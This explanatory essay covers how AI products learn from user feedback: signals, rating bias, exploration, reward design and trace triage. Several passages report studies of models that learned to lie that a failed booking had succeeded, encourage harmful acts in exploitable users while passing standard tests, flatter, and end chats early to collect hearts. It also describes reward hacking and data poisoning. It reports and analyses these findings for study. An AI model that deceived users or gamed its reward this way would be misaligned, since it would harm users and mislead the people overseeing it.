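# Products that learn from use: building the learning loop, controlling its updates and finding where it fails

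## How a product learns from use, and when it should

A product learns from use when its behaviour changes based on records of how people used it. For example, an email service might stop sending a newsletter to the junk folder because users kept moving it back, or a support assistant might stop recommending a form after dozens of customers complained that it does not exist. Most products of this kind run as services, so the operator sees the sessions and can change the program on its own servers without users installing anything.

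People who build AI systems usually call this continual learning. *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, an issue of the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, gives a working definition in which a deployed system captures its own experience, turns it into a durable improvement, checks that the improvement breaks nothing else, and carries it forward. The definition needs the check because a change that fixes one answer but spoils ten others makes the product worse.

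Developers can plan and ship an ordinary software update without drawing on how people use the product. In practice, it can be hard to separate such updates from learning from use, since a developer who reads complaints and rewrites an instruction in response is learning from use by hand. In *Learning Loops in the Age of AI*, Bosch and Olsson (2026) draw on years of case studies with software companies to distinguish the data that comes back from the field from the action a company takes on it. In their experience, most companies have ample data, but a company has a learning loop only when that data leads to action. People, machine-learning code or AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools) can each take that action.

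A fixed model does not learn from use, although it can appear to. Most AI assistants are built on a language model whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay the same after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that praise or correction in a chat does not change them. The assistant may still do better for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of the text the model reads. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement disappears when that text is removed.

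A product can also give up-to-date answers by looking up fresh documents, without learning from use. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, a program fetches relevant passages from a database and gives them to the model with the user's question. An assistant that reads today's price list can quote today's price even if nobody has ever used it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests the difference between learning a fact and reading it in the prompt. The experiment trains 20 facts into a model one at a time. After each fact, the model must answer a question without seeing the fact, so a right answer can only come from the weights. For comparison, the original model, without this training, gets the same question with the fact in its prompt. The experiment also retests earlier facts, since every new round of training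 alters the weights that hold them.

### The learning loop, once round

An invented delivery company has a support assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day. The assistant resolves 80% of them, meaning that the conversation ends without a member of staff taking over, and customers leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 2% of all conversations. That makes 8,000 resolved conversations, 2,000 handovers and 200 ratings a day. All figures for the company, here and later, are invented, but the setting is ordinary. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, found in its late-2025 survey, *State of Agent Engineering*, that customer service was the most common main use for agents, at 26.5%.

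One of the 2,000 handovers might begin with a customer asking why her parcel's status has been "awaiting documents" since Friday. The assistant tells her to wait two days. She waits, comes back annoyed and asks for a person. The person who takes over sees that the sender left out a customs code and sends her a link for adding it. The parcel moves the same afternoon.

The company's servers have stored a trace of this, the full record of the session with its messages, tool calls, errors and results. The developer then looks in the trace for a signal, a recorded action or outcome that counts as evidence that a response was good or bad. Her return is a signal that the first answer failed, and the staff member's reply is a signal of what would have worked. Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, emphasises this difference in a talk (Karanam, in *Continual Learning*). After a thumbs-down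 or an abandoned session, the developer knows to penalise the response but not what the right one was, while a visible correction provides both pieces of information. On that view, the assistant's 2,000 daily handovers are much more useful than its 200 ratings.

The next step is triage, which means sorting cases by kind and urgency and sending each to the person or program that should handle it. Suppose the same complaint turns up 60 times in a week. A person or program then makes an update, which can be any change to how the product behaves. The simplest update here is a new line in the assistant's instructions: when the status is "awaiting documents", check for a missing customs code before advising anyone to wait.

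Even a line like that can do harm, since it might make the assistant ask about customs codes for parcels that never leave the country. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this as the central difficulty. A single user message may imply several changes, each right only under certain conditions, or it may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. So the update has to pass a release gate, the tests and approvals required before a change reaches users. The company replays old conversations through the new version and compares the answers with those of an anchor version, a fixed earlier version against which every later one is measured. If the update passes, a small share of customers gets it first, and if handovers jump, the company performs a rollback, which restores the previous version. The next week's traces then come from the changed assistant, and the loop starts again.

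### What can change, and for whom

An update can change one of three layers: the product's memory, its harness or the model's weights. Memory consists of notes the product stores from past use and reads in later sessions, such as "this customer wants parcels left with the neighbour". The harness is the instructions, tools and program code around the model. The weights change only through training, which adjusts them to increase the reward, a number computed from the signals.

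The layer that changes largely determines who is affected. A note in one customer's memory affects that customer, although a company can also keep shared notes. A new instruction in the harness affects everyone who uses the assistant, and so do new weights, unless the company keeps separate versions for separate clients. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, has made separate versions affordable. Transformer compares the storage each set needs to that of one short phone video.

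Karanam sorts lessons by how widely they apply. If a user never wants a certain feature, he would put that lesson in the user's context. He would keep a plain fact, such as a company's removal from the stock exchange, out of the weights and supply it through the harness. If a tool call fails repeatedly for everybody, he would train the model to use the tool better. That last recommendation slightly reflects his business of selling training, since a clearer description of the tool in the harness may fix the same fault in an hour. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from deployment feedback while their weights stay frozen.

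### Drift

People usually want a product to keep learning because the world changes. Drift is a change over time in the product's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the delivery company opens in Portugal and a tenth of the questions arrive in Portuguese, the inputs have drifted. A change in the correct answers can be harder to notice because the questions may stay the same. If a country abolishes its duty exemption for parcels worth less than €150, customers still ask, "Do I have to pay anything on a €90 jacket?", but the old answer, no, is now wrong.

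The company's headline figures might not change, because the customer thanks the assistant and the conversation counts as resolved a week before the parcel gets stuck. Ratings would hardly help, because there would be so few of them. If customs questions make up 1% of conversations, that is 100 a day. If customers rate 2% of those, the company gets two ratings a day and would need 50 days to collect 100.

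This example also shows a limit of learning from use. The authorities published the new rule before it took effect, so the quickest fix is to add its text to the sources the assistant consults. It would make no sense to wait for 50 days of confused customers to teach it the same thing. Learning from use is more valuable for changes that no document announces, such as customs officers in one port starting to send back parcels that have handwritten forms. The staff who take over conversations from the assistant will know about that within days.

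### From spam filters to live training

Products learned from use long before language models. In the early 2000s, spam filters counted how often each word appeared in messages that users marked as junk and in messages they kept, and updated the counts as users sorted more mail. At far greater scale, advertising companies used models to estimate the chance that a person would click on an advertisement, and continuously updated the models with whether people clicked. In both cases the output was a single score, and users quickly supplied the correct answer, or something near it, for free.

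Language model developers instead trained in large batches, tested the result and froze it. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new material overwrites what it had learned. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is just as inevitable in large models. Another reason is that users could damage a model if every message could change its weights. Well-meaning users would in time wear away its original training, and hostile ones could teach it to be racist. The hostile case is called data poisoning, which means deliberately feeding a system false examples or ratings so that it learns something harmful.

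From 2025, several companies set out to build models that keep learning after release. In October of that year, BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup* reported the launch of Adaption Labs, which aims to build systems that adapt in real time without the heavy computation of standard training. Engram, another start-up, wants to train new knowledge deep into a model's weights, though its co-founder Jessy Lin acknowledges in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that people now solve the problem by managing what goes into the prompt. The coding editor Cursor has gone furthest in public, retraining on its users' sessions in cycles of about five hours.

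Trajectory has raised the most money of the newcomers described here. Its founders came from Google DeepMind, Apple and the coding company Windsurf, and it launched in May 2026 with $15 million. It later raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Its platform takes an openly available model, adapts it to a client's product and retrains it on the failures that turn up in use. One early client, Decagon, makes support assistants much like the invented one, and Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) describes the training material as the conversations that the AI could not resolve and passed to a person. The word "continual" still needs some care, because models on the platform get new training weekly, and updates every hour or after every interaction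 are a goal, according to MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop*. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 start-ups with some version of the loop at the core of their business, which is evidence of what investors expect but not much evidence of how well the loops work.

### What is common now

Most companies take a simpler approach and use the model as the supplier delivers it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use or in pilots between April and November 2025. Fourteen used models without further training. Five did some fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on examples of the task at hand), and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error to increase a reward). Automatic rewriting of instructions was also rare. In the accompanying survey, 9% of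 deployed agents relied on it, while people wrote the prompts for 79%, often with a model's help. Teams left the weights alone because they would have to redo the fine-tuning when the supplier released a better model.

Two larger surveys found similar results. In LangChain's survey, which had 1,340 responses, 57% of organisations were not fine-tuning. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) had 1,048 responses, and most respondents were not fine-tuning either. All three samples lean towards people already keen on the technology, so the true share of organisations that fine-tune may well be lower. That share is also only an upper limit on how many learn from use this way, because it includes any company that fine-tuned once on its old manuals and learned nothing from its users.

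Recording, by contrast, is nearly universal. In the LangChain survey, 89% of organisations could observe what their agents did, but only 52% ran them against a set of test cases before release. This fits what Bosch and Olsson saw in other kinds of software, where there was plenty of data but much less infrastructure for acting on it safely. Gradient Flow expects memory notes and revised instructions, with a person approving each change, to spread first because they are cheap and easy to inspect and undo. Routinely updating a model's weights remains rare, and some companies could not do it even if the technique were perfect. Harvey, which makes AI for law firms and is a Trajectory client, says in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that it cannot train on its customers' data.

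### Whether to learn at all

A team first has to decide whether its product should learn from use at all. For many purposes, a fixed model works well with up-to-date documents and a new release every few months.

Learning from use depends heavily on feedback, which should be frequent, come soon after the response, and reflect the outcome that matters. Programming suits this well because code compiles or fails, and tests pass or fail, within minutes. Pan and colleagues contrast this with an insurance agent whose mistakes surface only later, as financial losses or delays in a patient's approval. Teams most easily go wrong in matching the feedback to the real outcome. If the delivery company rewards its assistant for avoiding handovers, the assistant may learn to make the staff hard to reach, and the drop in handovers would look like success on the dashboard. Raising the reward in a way the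 designers did not want is called reward hacking.

Errors should also be inexpensive and reversible. A rollback restores the earlier version of the assistant, but it can't undo the return of parcels already sent back. In an invented example, an update raises the resolved share from 80% to 81%, which avoids 100 handovers a day and saves €400 at €4 each. The same update gives ten customers a day wrong customs advice, and their parcels are returned at €50 each, which costs €500 a day. The company therefore loses €100 a day overall, even though the resolved share, its main figure, has improved.

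Finally, the world has to change enough, in ways that documents do not capture, to justify the risk. Part of that risk is that each update invalidates earlier testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main constraint on continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification, more than computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those records describe a model that is no longer running. The paper proposes a way to continue learning without altering the released file, but marks one of the eight steps in its argument as unresolved.

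The delivery assistant meets most of these conditions. Its two thousand handovers a day provide frequent feedback, much of it including the right answer. For the most common question, where a parcel is, the outcome is known within days. Most mistakes require only an apology, and routes, depots and customers' habits change all the time. The company should let the assistant learn, beginning with its memory and instructions, but should exclude customs duties and refunds from automatic learning because feedback on them comes late and errors cost money. Training the weights costs more, so it can wait until changes to memory and instructions stop yielding improvements.

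Another invented example is a bedside alarm that warns nurses when a hospital patient is about to deteriorate. One ward may have only a handful of real emergencies a month, so good evidence accumulates slowly. Nurses press "silence" much more often, but that can mean a false alarm, a noisy night or that the nurse is already at the bed. An alarm that learned from the button would sound less often, at the risk that nobody would come to a patient who needed help. Successful warnings would also distort what it learned, because when a warning brings a doctor in time and the patient stays stable, the record looks just like a false alarm. This is a feedback loop, in which a product's output changes the data it later learns from.

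The alarm should not adjust itself while patients depend on it. Wards get new sensors and different patients, which is a reason to change the alarm, but engineers should do this by building a new version away from the ward, using records that clinicians have checked. The hospital then approves the new version before it reaches the ward, as does the regulator where medical-device rules require it.

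## Turning what users do into a learning signal

A team that lets its product learn has to choose which signals to trust. Users give explicit signals knowingly, for example by clicking thumbs up or down or by writing a correction. Implicit signals come from what users do anyway, such as accepting a suggestion, repeating a question or reopening a support ticket.

Implicit signals are far more common than explicit feedback. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people experience AI assistants, searched 40,000 dialogue sessions and found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 65 clicks on the dislike button. Simple rules picked out the repeats and a language model checked them, so those counts are estimates. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied the tone of 372 professional developers' messages to an AI assistant. Tone gave a signal in about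 8% of interactions, more than 13 times the rate of explicit feedback.

The drawback is ambiguity. A customer who asks "Where is my parcel?" twice may have had a useless answer the first time, or may just be checking again the next morning. Other signals have their own weaknesses:

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Why it can mislead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One click | Seconds | The customer may be rating the courier | Everyone who does not rate, and what the right answer was |
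| Written correction | Minutes of a user's or employee's time | Minutes to hours | It may be wrong, or right only for that case | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Accepted suggestion | Nothing extra | Seconds | People accept text and then delete it | Suggestions the product never showed |
| Repeated question | Software to detect it | Minutes to days | The user may only want an update | People who gave up or telephoned |
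| Reopened ticket | Nothing extra | Days to weeks | People raise new problems under old ticket numbers | Customers who left for a competitor |

A customer who types "OK, thanks anyway" may have given up, so a program that counts thanks as success can reinforce a failed answer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's judgment only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. For the delivery company, this means believing a customer who reports that a link does not open, but giving much less weight to a customer's satisfaction with an explanation of customs law, because few customers know the law.

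A user's next message can also contain more than a verdict, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on it directly. In its example, a user asks for YES or NO, the assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer was supposed to be one word. The method makes the model score its original reply twice, piece by piece, once with the complaint in view and once without it. The learning signal for each piece is the difference

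log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model assigns, x is the conversation up to the reply, o is the complaint and yᵢ is the piece in question. The surplus words should become less likely once the complaint is in view. Their difference is then negative, and training makes such words rarer. Nobody has to write out the right answer.

The evidence on how well follow-up messages work as a learning signal is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from two large collections of real chats. Training a model on what users complained about, not just on the fact that they complained, improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

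### Who leaves a rating

The delivery company's 200 daily ratings come from customers who chose to rate, so they may not represent customers as a whole. Suppose 8,000 of the day's 10,000 customers are satisfied and 1% of them leave a thumbs up, while 6% of the 2,000 dissatisfied customers leave a thumbs down. That gives 80 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down. The dashboard shows 40% satisfaction (80 of 200), when the true figure is 80%.

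Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias. A year of ratings, 73,000 in all, would give the company a very precise estimate of satisfaction among customers who rate, not among all customers. Comparisons over time can also mislead. If a redesign makes the rating buttons harder to find after a complaint, and only 3% of dissatisfied customers now rate, reported satisfaction rises from 40% to 57% although the assistant has not changed. These errors occur even if nobody rates dishonestly to steer the product.

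If the company knew the two response rates, it could correct the bias by dividing each count by its rate, which gives 80 ÷ 0.01 = 8,000 satisfied customers and 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 dissatisfied ones. But it can't work out those rates from the ratings alone, because 4,000 satisfied and 6,000 dissatisfied customers who all rate 2% of the time would also produce 80 and 120. To tell the two cases apart, the company needs outside evidence, such as a phone survey of a random sample of customers in which most of them answer. Without that, the company can still use ratings to find bad conversations to read, but not to measure how many there are.

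The design of the feedback tool also affects what a rating means. Academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay studied this together in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026). They first inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. From the other 32, they compiled a list of common designs and faults. Next, 24 eBay experts in fields such as design, law and engineering each judged the feedback tools of three products against 11 criteria. Finally, they built a clickable prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it to report an imagined problem, such as a biased or inaccurate response.

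Products almost always asked for complaints but much less often for praise, which can tilt the ratings further. Testers also disagreed about what they were rating with a thumb. Even when a feature had produced only one item, some thought they were rating that item and others the whole feature. A learning loop that attaches every thumbs-down to the latest answer will therefore penalise some good answers. Some testers with a serious or technical problem passed over the thumbs at first and looked for a way to report it, because they took the thumbs for a simple vote, so the worst failures may be missing from the ratings.

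Frik and colleagues recommend placing clearly visible thumbs directly below the answer, with a label that invites feedback and, for complex features, specifies which part the feedback is about. They also recommend an optional list of common problems, a text box and a separate "Report a problem" route. Testers preferred the thumbs to five stars, which one tester said had "too many shades of gray".

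The study covered only free, popular services in English. All the experts worked for eBay, and all the testers were eBay users aged 36 to 70. Thirteen interviews can reveal confusing wording, but they cannot show whether the new design would bring in more ratings or a fairer mix of raters.

### Outcomes that never enter the log

Even if every customer rated every reply, the log would contain outcomes only for the answers the assistant gave. When the assistant tells someone to wait two days, the company finds out what happened after that advice, but not what would have happened if the assistant had asked about a missing customs code.

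Entire groups of cases can be missing too. Suppose the assistant passes every refund request above €100 to staff. Its record then covers only small refunds, and a 95% success rate on those is little evidence that it could handle large ones, where customers argue more and fraud pays better. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they see repayments only from people they lent to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get an outcome.

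The handovers supply the company's best corrections, but they are selective in another way. They provide right answers only for conversations that went wrong visibly enough for the customer to ask for a person. A customer who left happy with the outdated answer that a €90 jacket was duty-free didn't ask for one, so that conversation produced no correction.

### Trying other answers at random

Randomised exploration fills part of the gap. In a small share of cases, chosen at random, the product gives a reply it would not normally choose and records the probability of doing so. Suppose the assistant normally tells the customer to wait (reply A) but, with probability 0.1, asks about the customs code instead (reply B). Over 1,000 cases, it shows B 100 times, and 60 of those cases end well.

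The inverse-propensity estimate uses these results to work out how often B would succeed if the assistant always used it:

V(B) = (1/n) × Σ 1[aᵢ = B] × rᵢ / pᵢ

The sum runs over all n cases. The term 1[aᵢ = B] is 1 if case i got reply B and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The propensity pᵢ is the probability that the assistant would show B in that case. Dividing by 0.1 makes each success count as ten, since it stands for ten similar cases, nine of which got reply A. The estimate is (1/1,000) × 60 × 10 = 0.6.

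A plain average, 60 out of 100, gives the same answer here because every case had the same chance of getting B. The weighting matters when the chances differ. Suppose 500 cases are easy and 500 are hard, and B succeeds in 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If the assistant shows B with probability 0.5 in easy cases and 0.1 in hard ones, it shows B in 250 easy cases, with 200 successes, and in 50 hard cases, with 10 successes. The plain average is 210 out of 300, or 70%. The weighted estimate is (200 ÷ 0.5 + 10 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000, or 50%, which is the true success rate of using B for everyone. Dividing the thumbs by their response rates corrected the satisfaction figure in the same way, but here the company knows the probabilities because it sets them.

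The method fails if the assistant does not record the probability when it makes the choice, or if some kinds of cases have no chance of getting B. For example, if business customers never see B, weighting can't show how well B would work for them. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, because a single success at probability 0.001 counts as a thousand successes. Even the estimate of 0.6 in the first example has a rough 95% range from 0.45 to 0.75, so it can't show whether B is better than a reply that succeeds 55% of the time.

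Gaining this knowledge leaves some users worse off. If A would have succeeded in 70% of the cases, showing B to 100 customers meant that about ten of them missed a good outcome. Later customers benefit from what the company learned, but those ten do not. Customers with the same question also get different treatment, which can be hard to defend when money is involved. The delivery company can reasonably randomise between two replies if its staff would accept either, such as two ways of asking for a tracking number. It should exclude customs advice from such experiments, as it does from automatic learning. Staff can test alternatives on old customs cases instead.

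### How Cursor rewards a suggestion

Tab, a feature of Cursor's editor, predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the feature on these decisions, using them as an implicit signal alongside random variation. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a weak signal adds up quickly.

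Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes no model could guess what the programmer will do next. One solution is a separate filter, like the one Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot had in 2022, which computed a score from 11 features of the situation and suppressed any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used the reward to teach the suggesting model itself when to show nothing.

In Jain's illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

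0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15 and one with a 10% chance has −0.15, so a model that maximises the reward shows the first and withholds the second. More generally, if the reward is g for acceptance and −c for rejection, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when p exceeds c/(g + c). Choosing the reward therefore means deciding how many unwanted interruptions one useful suggestion is worth, which is three with these values. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

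Training lets the model vary its behaviour at random, then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so each training step starts with a release. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) and collect programmers' reactions to it.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If those figures cover a similar amount of work, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement. However, the figures are Cursor's own, and Jain gives only relative changes.

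However, when Tab shows nothing, Cursor can't learn whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If the model wrongly learns to suggest nothing in some kind of file, the mistake can persist, because it removes the data that would correct it. A programmer may also accept a line today and find a bug in it next week, after the model has already been rewarded for it. Cursor later had to deal with reward hacking in Composer, its model for longer coding tasks.

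### When approval becomes the goal

A model trained to get users' approval can get a higher reward by doing its job better or merely by pleasing people. OpenAI said a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one cause of the excessive flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described an early experiment in training a model on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users by scoring its replies and, in some scenarios, also writing the user's messages. After each round, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then let it talk to simulated users again. The conversations began from about 128,000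 prompts in 28 scenarios, which covered therapy-style talks, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking scenarios, the tool returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy scenarios, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

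Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy scenarios so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background descriptions and behaved properly with the rest. A company that looked only at average behaviour would probably miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it either, as the model scored the same on them as before training.

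The countermeasures worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made models look better on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking scenarios, this filtering stopped the lying, but the trained model began discouraging users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

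No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations in which a reply can please users and still harm them. They also call their setup for advice on risky actions unrealistic. The results show that such training can find people's weak spots, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary product.

Later work with real users found milder effects of the same kind. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The reward also included scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one.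 Users often give hearts at the end of a chat, and the version with the larger weight learned to say goodbye too early. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations turned into repeated farewells.

A 28% rise from 0.1% means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100, a gain too small to justify a 16% lower helpfulness score. The trial cannot show whether the model treated vulnerable people differently, because an average over a million prompts could hide that.

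Meta had similar problems with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore preferred long answers over clarifying questions. It also favoured flattery, because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when people exchange compliments. The delivery assistant would face the same problem, since asking about the customs code is a clarifying question. After a failed experiment, Nie and colleagues stopped using these predictions as a direct reward.

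Users can also give higher ratings to conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might weaken people's own judgement, for example by confirming a user's belief in being persecuted or by writing personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but conversations with more potential to weaken users' judgement got higher approval ratings. The study shows that the conflict between approval and benefit, which Williams and colleagues had to simulate, exists among real users, though it does not show that training on those ratings would make the problem worse.

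### Better evidence, and what it still misses

Waiting for the real outcome makes it harder for a pleasant but false answer to earn a reward. The delivery company could judge advice by whether the parcel arrived, and a shop could judge it by whether the customer returned the product. *Learning through Discernment* notes that such outcomes can reveal things the user could not see at the time. But the delivery company's results might take two weeks, and if it changes the assistant's instructions weekly, those results will be for a version it has already replaced twice. A strike at the port can also make good advice look bad. Even a perfectly recorded outcome doesn't show how other advice would have worked for that customer.

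*RLHS* (2025) simulates outcomes instead of waiting for them. Before judging an answer, people or models see a simulation of what happens to a user who follows it. Across three advisory tasks and experiments with people, training on these judgements made answers more useful than training on immediate ones, and users remained satisfied. The judgements are only as good as the simulation, though, and the paper acknowledges that a simple one may not be enough for processes with many stages.

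Having trained staff review randomly chosen conversations addresses a different fault, which is that ratings depend on who chooses to give them. If true satisfaction is 80% and the reviewers judge correctly, a sample of 200 conversations would usually give an estimate within six percentage points of that figure, whereas 200 volunteered thumbs ratings gave 40%. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 17 hours, so the company might do them once a week.

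Random samples often miss rare problems. A fault in one conversation out of 1,000 would turn up, on average, in one weekly sample out of five. Experts also disagree with each other. When Nie and colleagues trained a model on reviewers' choices of the more engaging reply, it matched a single reviewer's choice only about 60% of the time, compared with about 71% when three reviewers agreed. Experts' preferences may also differ from users', which is why Han and colleagues turned to user reactions. Williams and colleagues expect paid reviewers to be somewhat harder to manipulate, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it, but not immune.

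Combining several signals makes it harder for a model to score well by exploiting any one of them. Han and colleagues combined signals, but the goodbyes still increased, and they found that the practical way to limit them was to give the hearts less weight. Nie and colleagues went further and made trained reviewers' preferences the main reward. They used predicted thumbs only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers before adding the best to the training data.

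Combining signals helps much less if they all have the same weakness. In the case of the €90 jacket, the customer gives a thumbs-up, does not ask again and does not need a member of staff, so all three signals suggest that the answer was right when it was wrong. The later return of the parcel would be evidence of the mistake, but only if the company links it to the conversation from the week before. Until it can make that link, someone who knows the current customs rules has to check a sample of those answers.

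## Sorting cases and failures automatically

Nobody at the delivery company can read 10,000 conversations a day, so software has to do most of the sorting. During a conversation, one program either lets the assistant answer or hands the conversation to a member of staff. Afterwards, another program searches the stored traces for failures worth fixing. A bad handover decision hurts one customer, but a fault missed in the later sorting keeps hurting everyone who runs into it.

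### When a person should take over

Suppose a wrong answer costs the company €40 on average in refunds, repeat contacts and lost custom, and a reply from staff costs €4. If p is the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong, answering costs 40p on average and handing over costs 4. The company should therefore hand over when

40p > 4, that is, when p > 4/40 = 10%

An answer with a 5% chance of error has an expected cost of €2, so the assistant should give it. At 20% the expected cost is €8, and having a member of staff answer is cheaper.

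The threshold depends on the cost of the mistake. It is 8% for customs questions, where bad advice sends a parcel back at a cost of €50, and 80% for opening times, where a wrong answer costs the company €5. A single threshold for the whole product would send staff too many questions about opening times and too few about customs. The calculation also assumes that staff are always right. If they get 3% of cases wrong and each mistake costs €40, a handover costs 4 + 0.03 × 40 = €5.20, and the threshold rises from 10% to 13%. It rises further when a strike fills the queue, because every extra handover makes other customers wait.

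The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the answers given a 5% chance of error turn out wrong. A language model will produce a percentage whenever it is prompted for one, but the figure means little until someone has compared it with results. If the assistant estimates a 5% chance of error in each of 1,000 conversations when the true chance is 15%, the rule lets it answer all of them. The 150 errors cost €6,000, whereas staff could have handled the conversations for €4,000. If the assistant instead estimates 15% when the true chance is 5%, the company also loses €2,000, because it pays staff €4,000 to avoid 50 errors that would have cost €2,000.

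Probabilities can also be right on average even when cases that need a person don't reach staff. Suppose the assistant estimates an 8% chance of error for each of another 1,000 conversations, and 80 of its answers are wrong. If 900 of the conversations are tracking questions with 36 errors and 100 are customs questions with 44, the customs questions have an error rate of 44% and should all have gone to a person. The company will notice this only if it checks the error rate for each kind of question separately.

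To check the assistant's stated probabilities of error, the company can use the answers that staff grade in their weekly reviews and calculate how often answers at each probability were wrong. If answers marked 5% are wrong 15% of the time, the handover rule should treat 5% as 15%. Small samples limit the precision of this check, since 10 errors in 200 graded answers are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 9%. The log also has no outcomes for handed-over cases, because the customer never saw the assistant's answer. In those cases, the assistant can write a draft that only staff see, and they can mark whether it would have been right. The company has to repeat the check after every update and whenever the facts behind the answers change. If a country abolishes its duty exemption, for example, the assistant will still say that a €90 jacket is duty-free and give the same probability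 of error as before.

### From thousands of traces to a draft fix

Reading one day's 2,000 handovers would take 167 hours at five minutes each. Replit, whose agent builds complete applications from plain-language descriptions, used to wait for users to report problems. An engineer then asked the user for identifying details and pieced the session together from several tools, according to *How Replit identifies patterns across millions of AI sessions*, a customer story by Braintrust, which supplies Replit's monitoring software.

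ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), which summarises Replit's own account, describes how Replit now sorts its traces with a system called Telescope. Telescope first rebuilds each session from the user's messages, the agent's replies, tool calls, errors and other records. It then writes a short summary of what went wrong, backed by evidence from the trace, and converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Finally, an algorithm called HDBSCAN groups the summaries into clusters where many points lie close together and leaves isolated points out. Engineers don't have to specify the number of clusters or their topics in advance, so a fault that none of them has thought of can still form a cluster.

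The summary matters because raw conversations can be similar in language or tone without sharing the same failure. One customer with a missing customs code might write angrily in Portuguese and another politely in English, but both conversations would be summarized as the assistant advising the customer to wait when the sender had left out a code. But every later step depends on the summary, so if it attributes the problem to an impatient customer, the case ends up in the wrong cluster.

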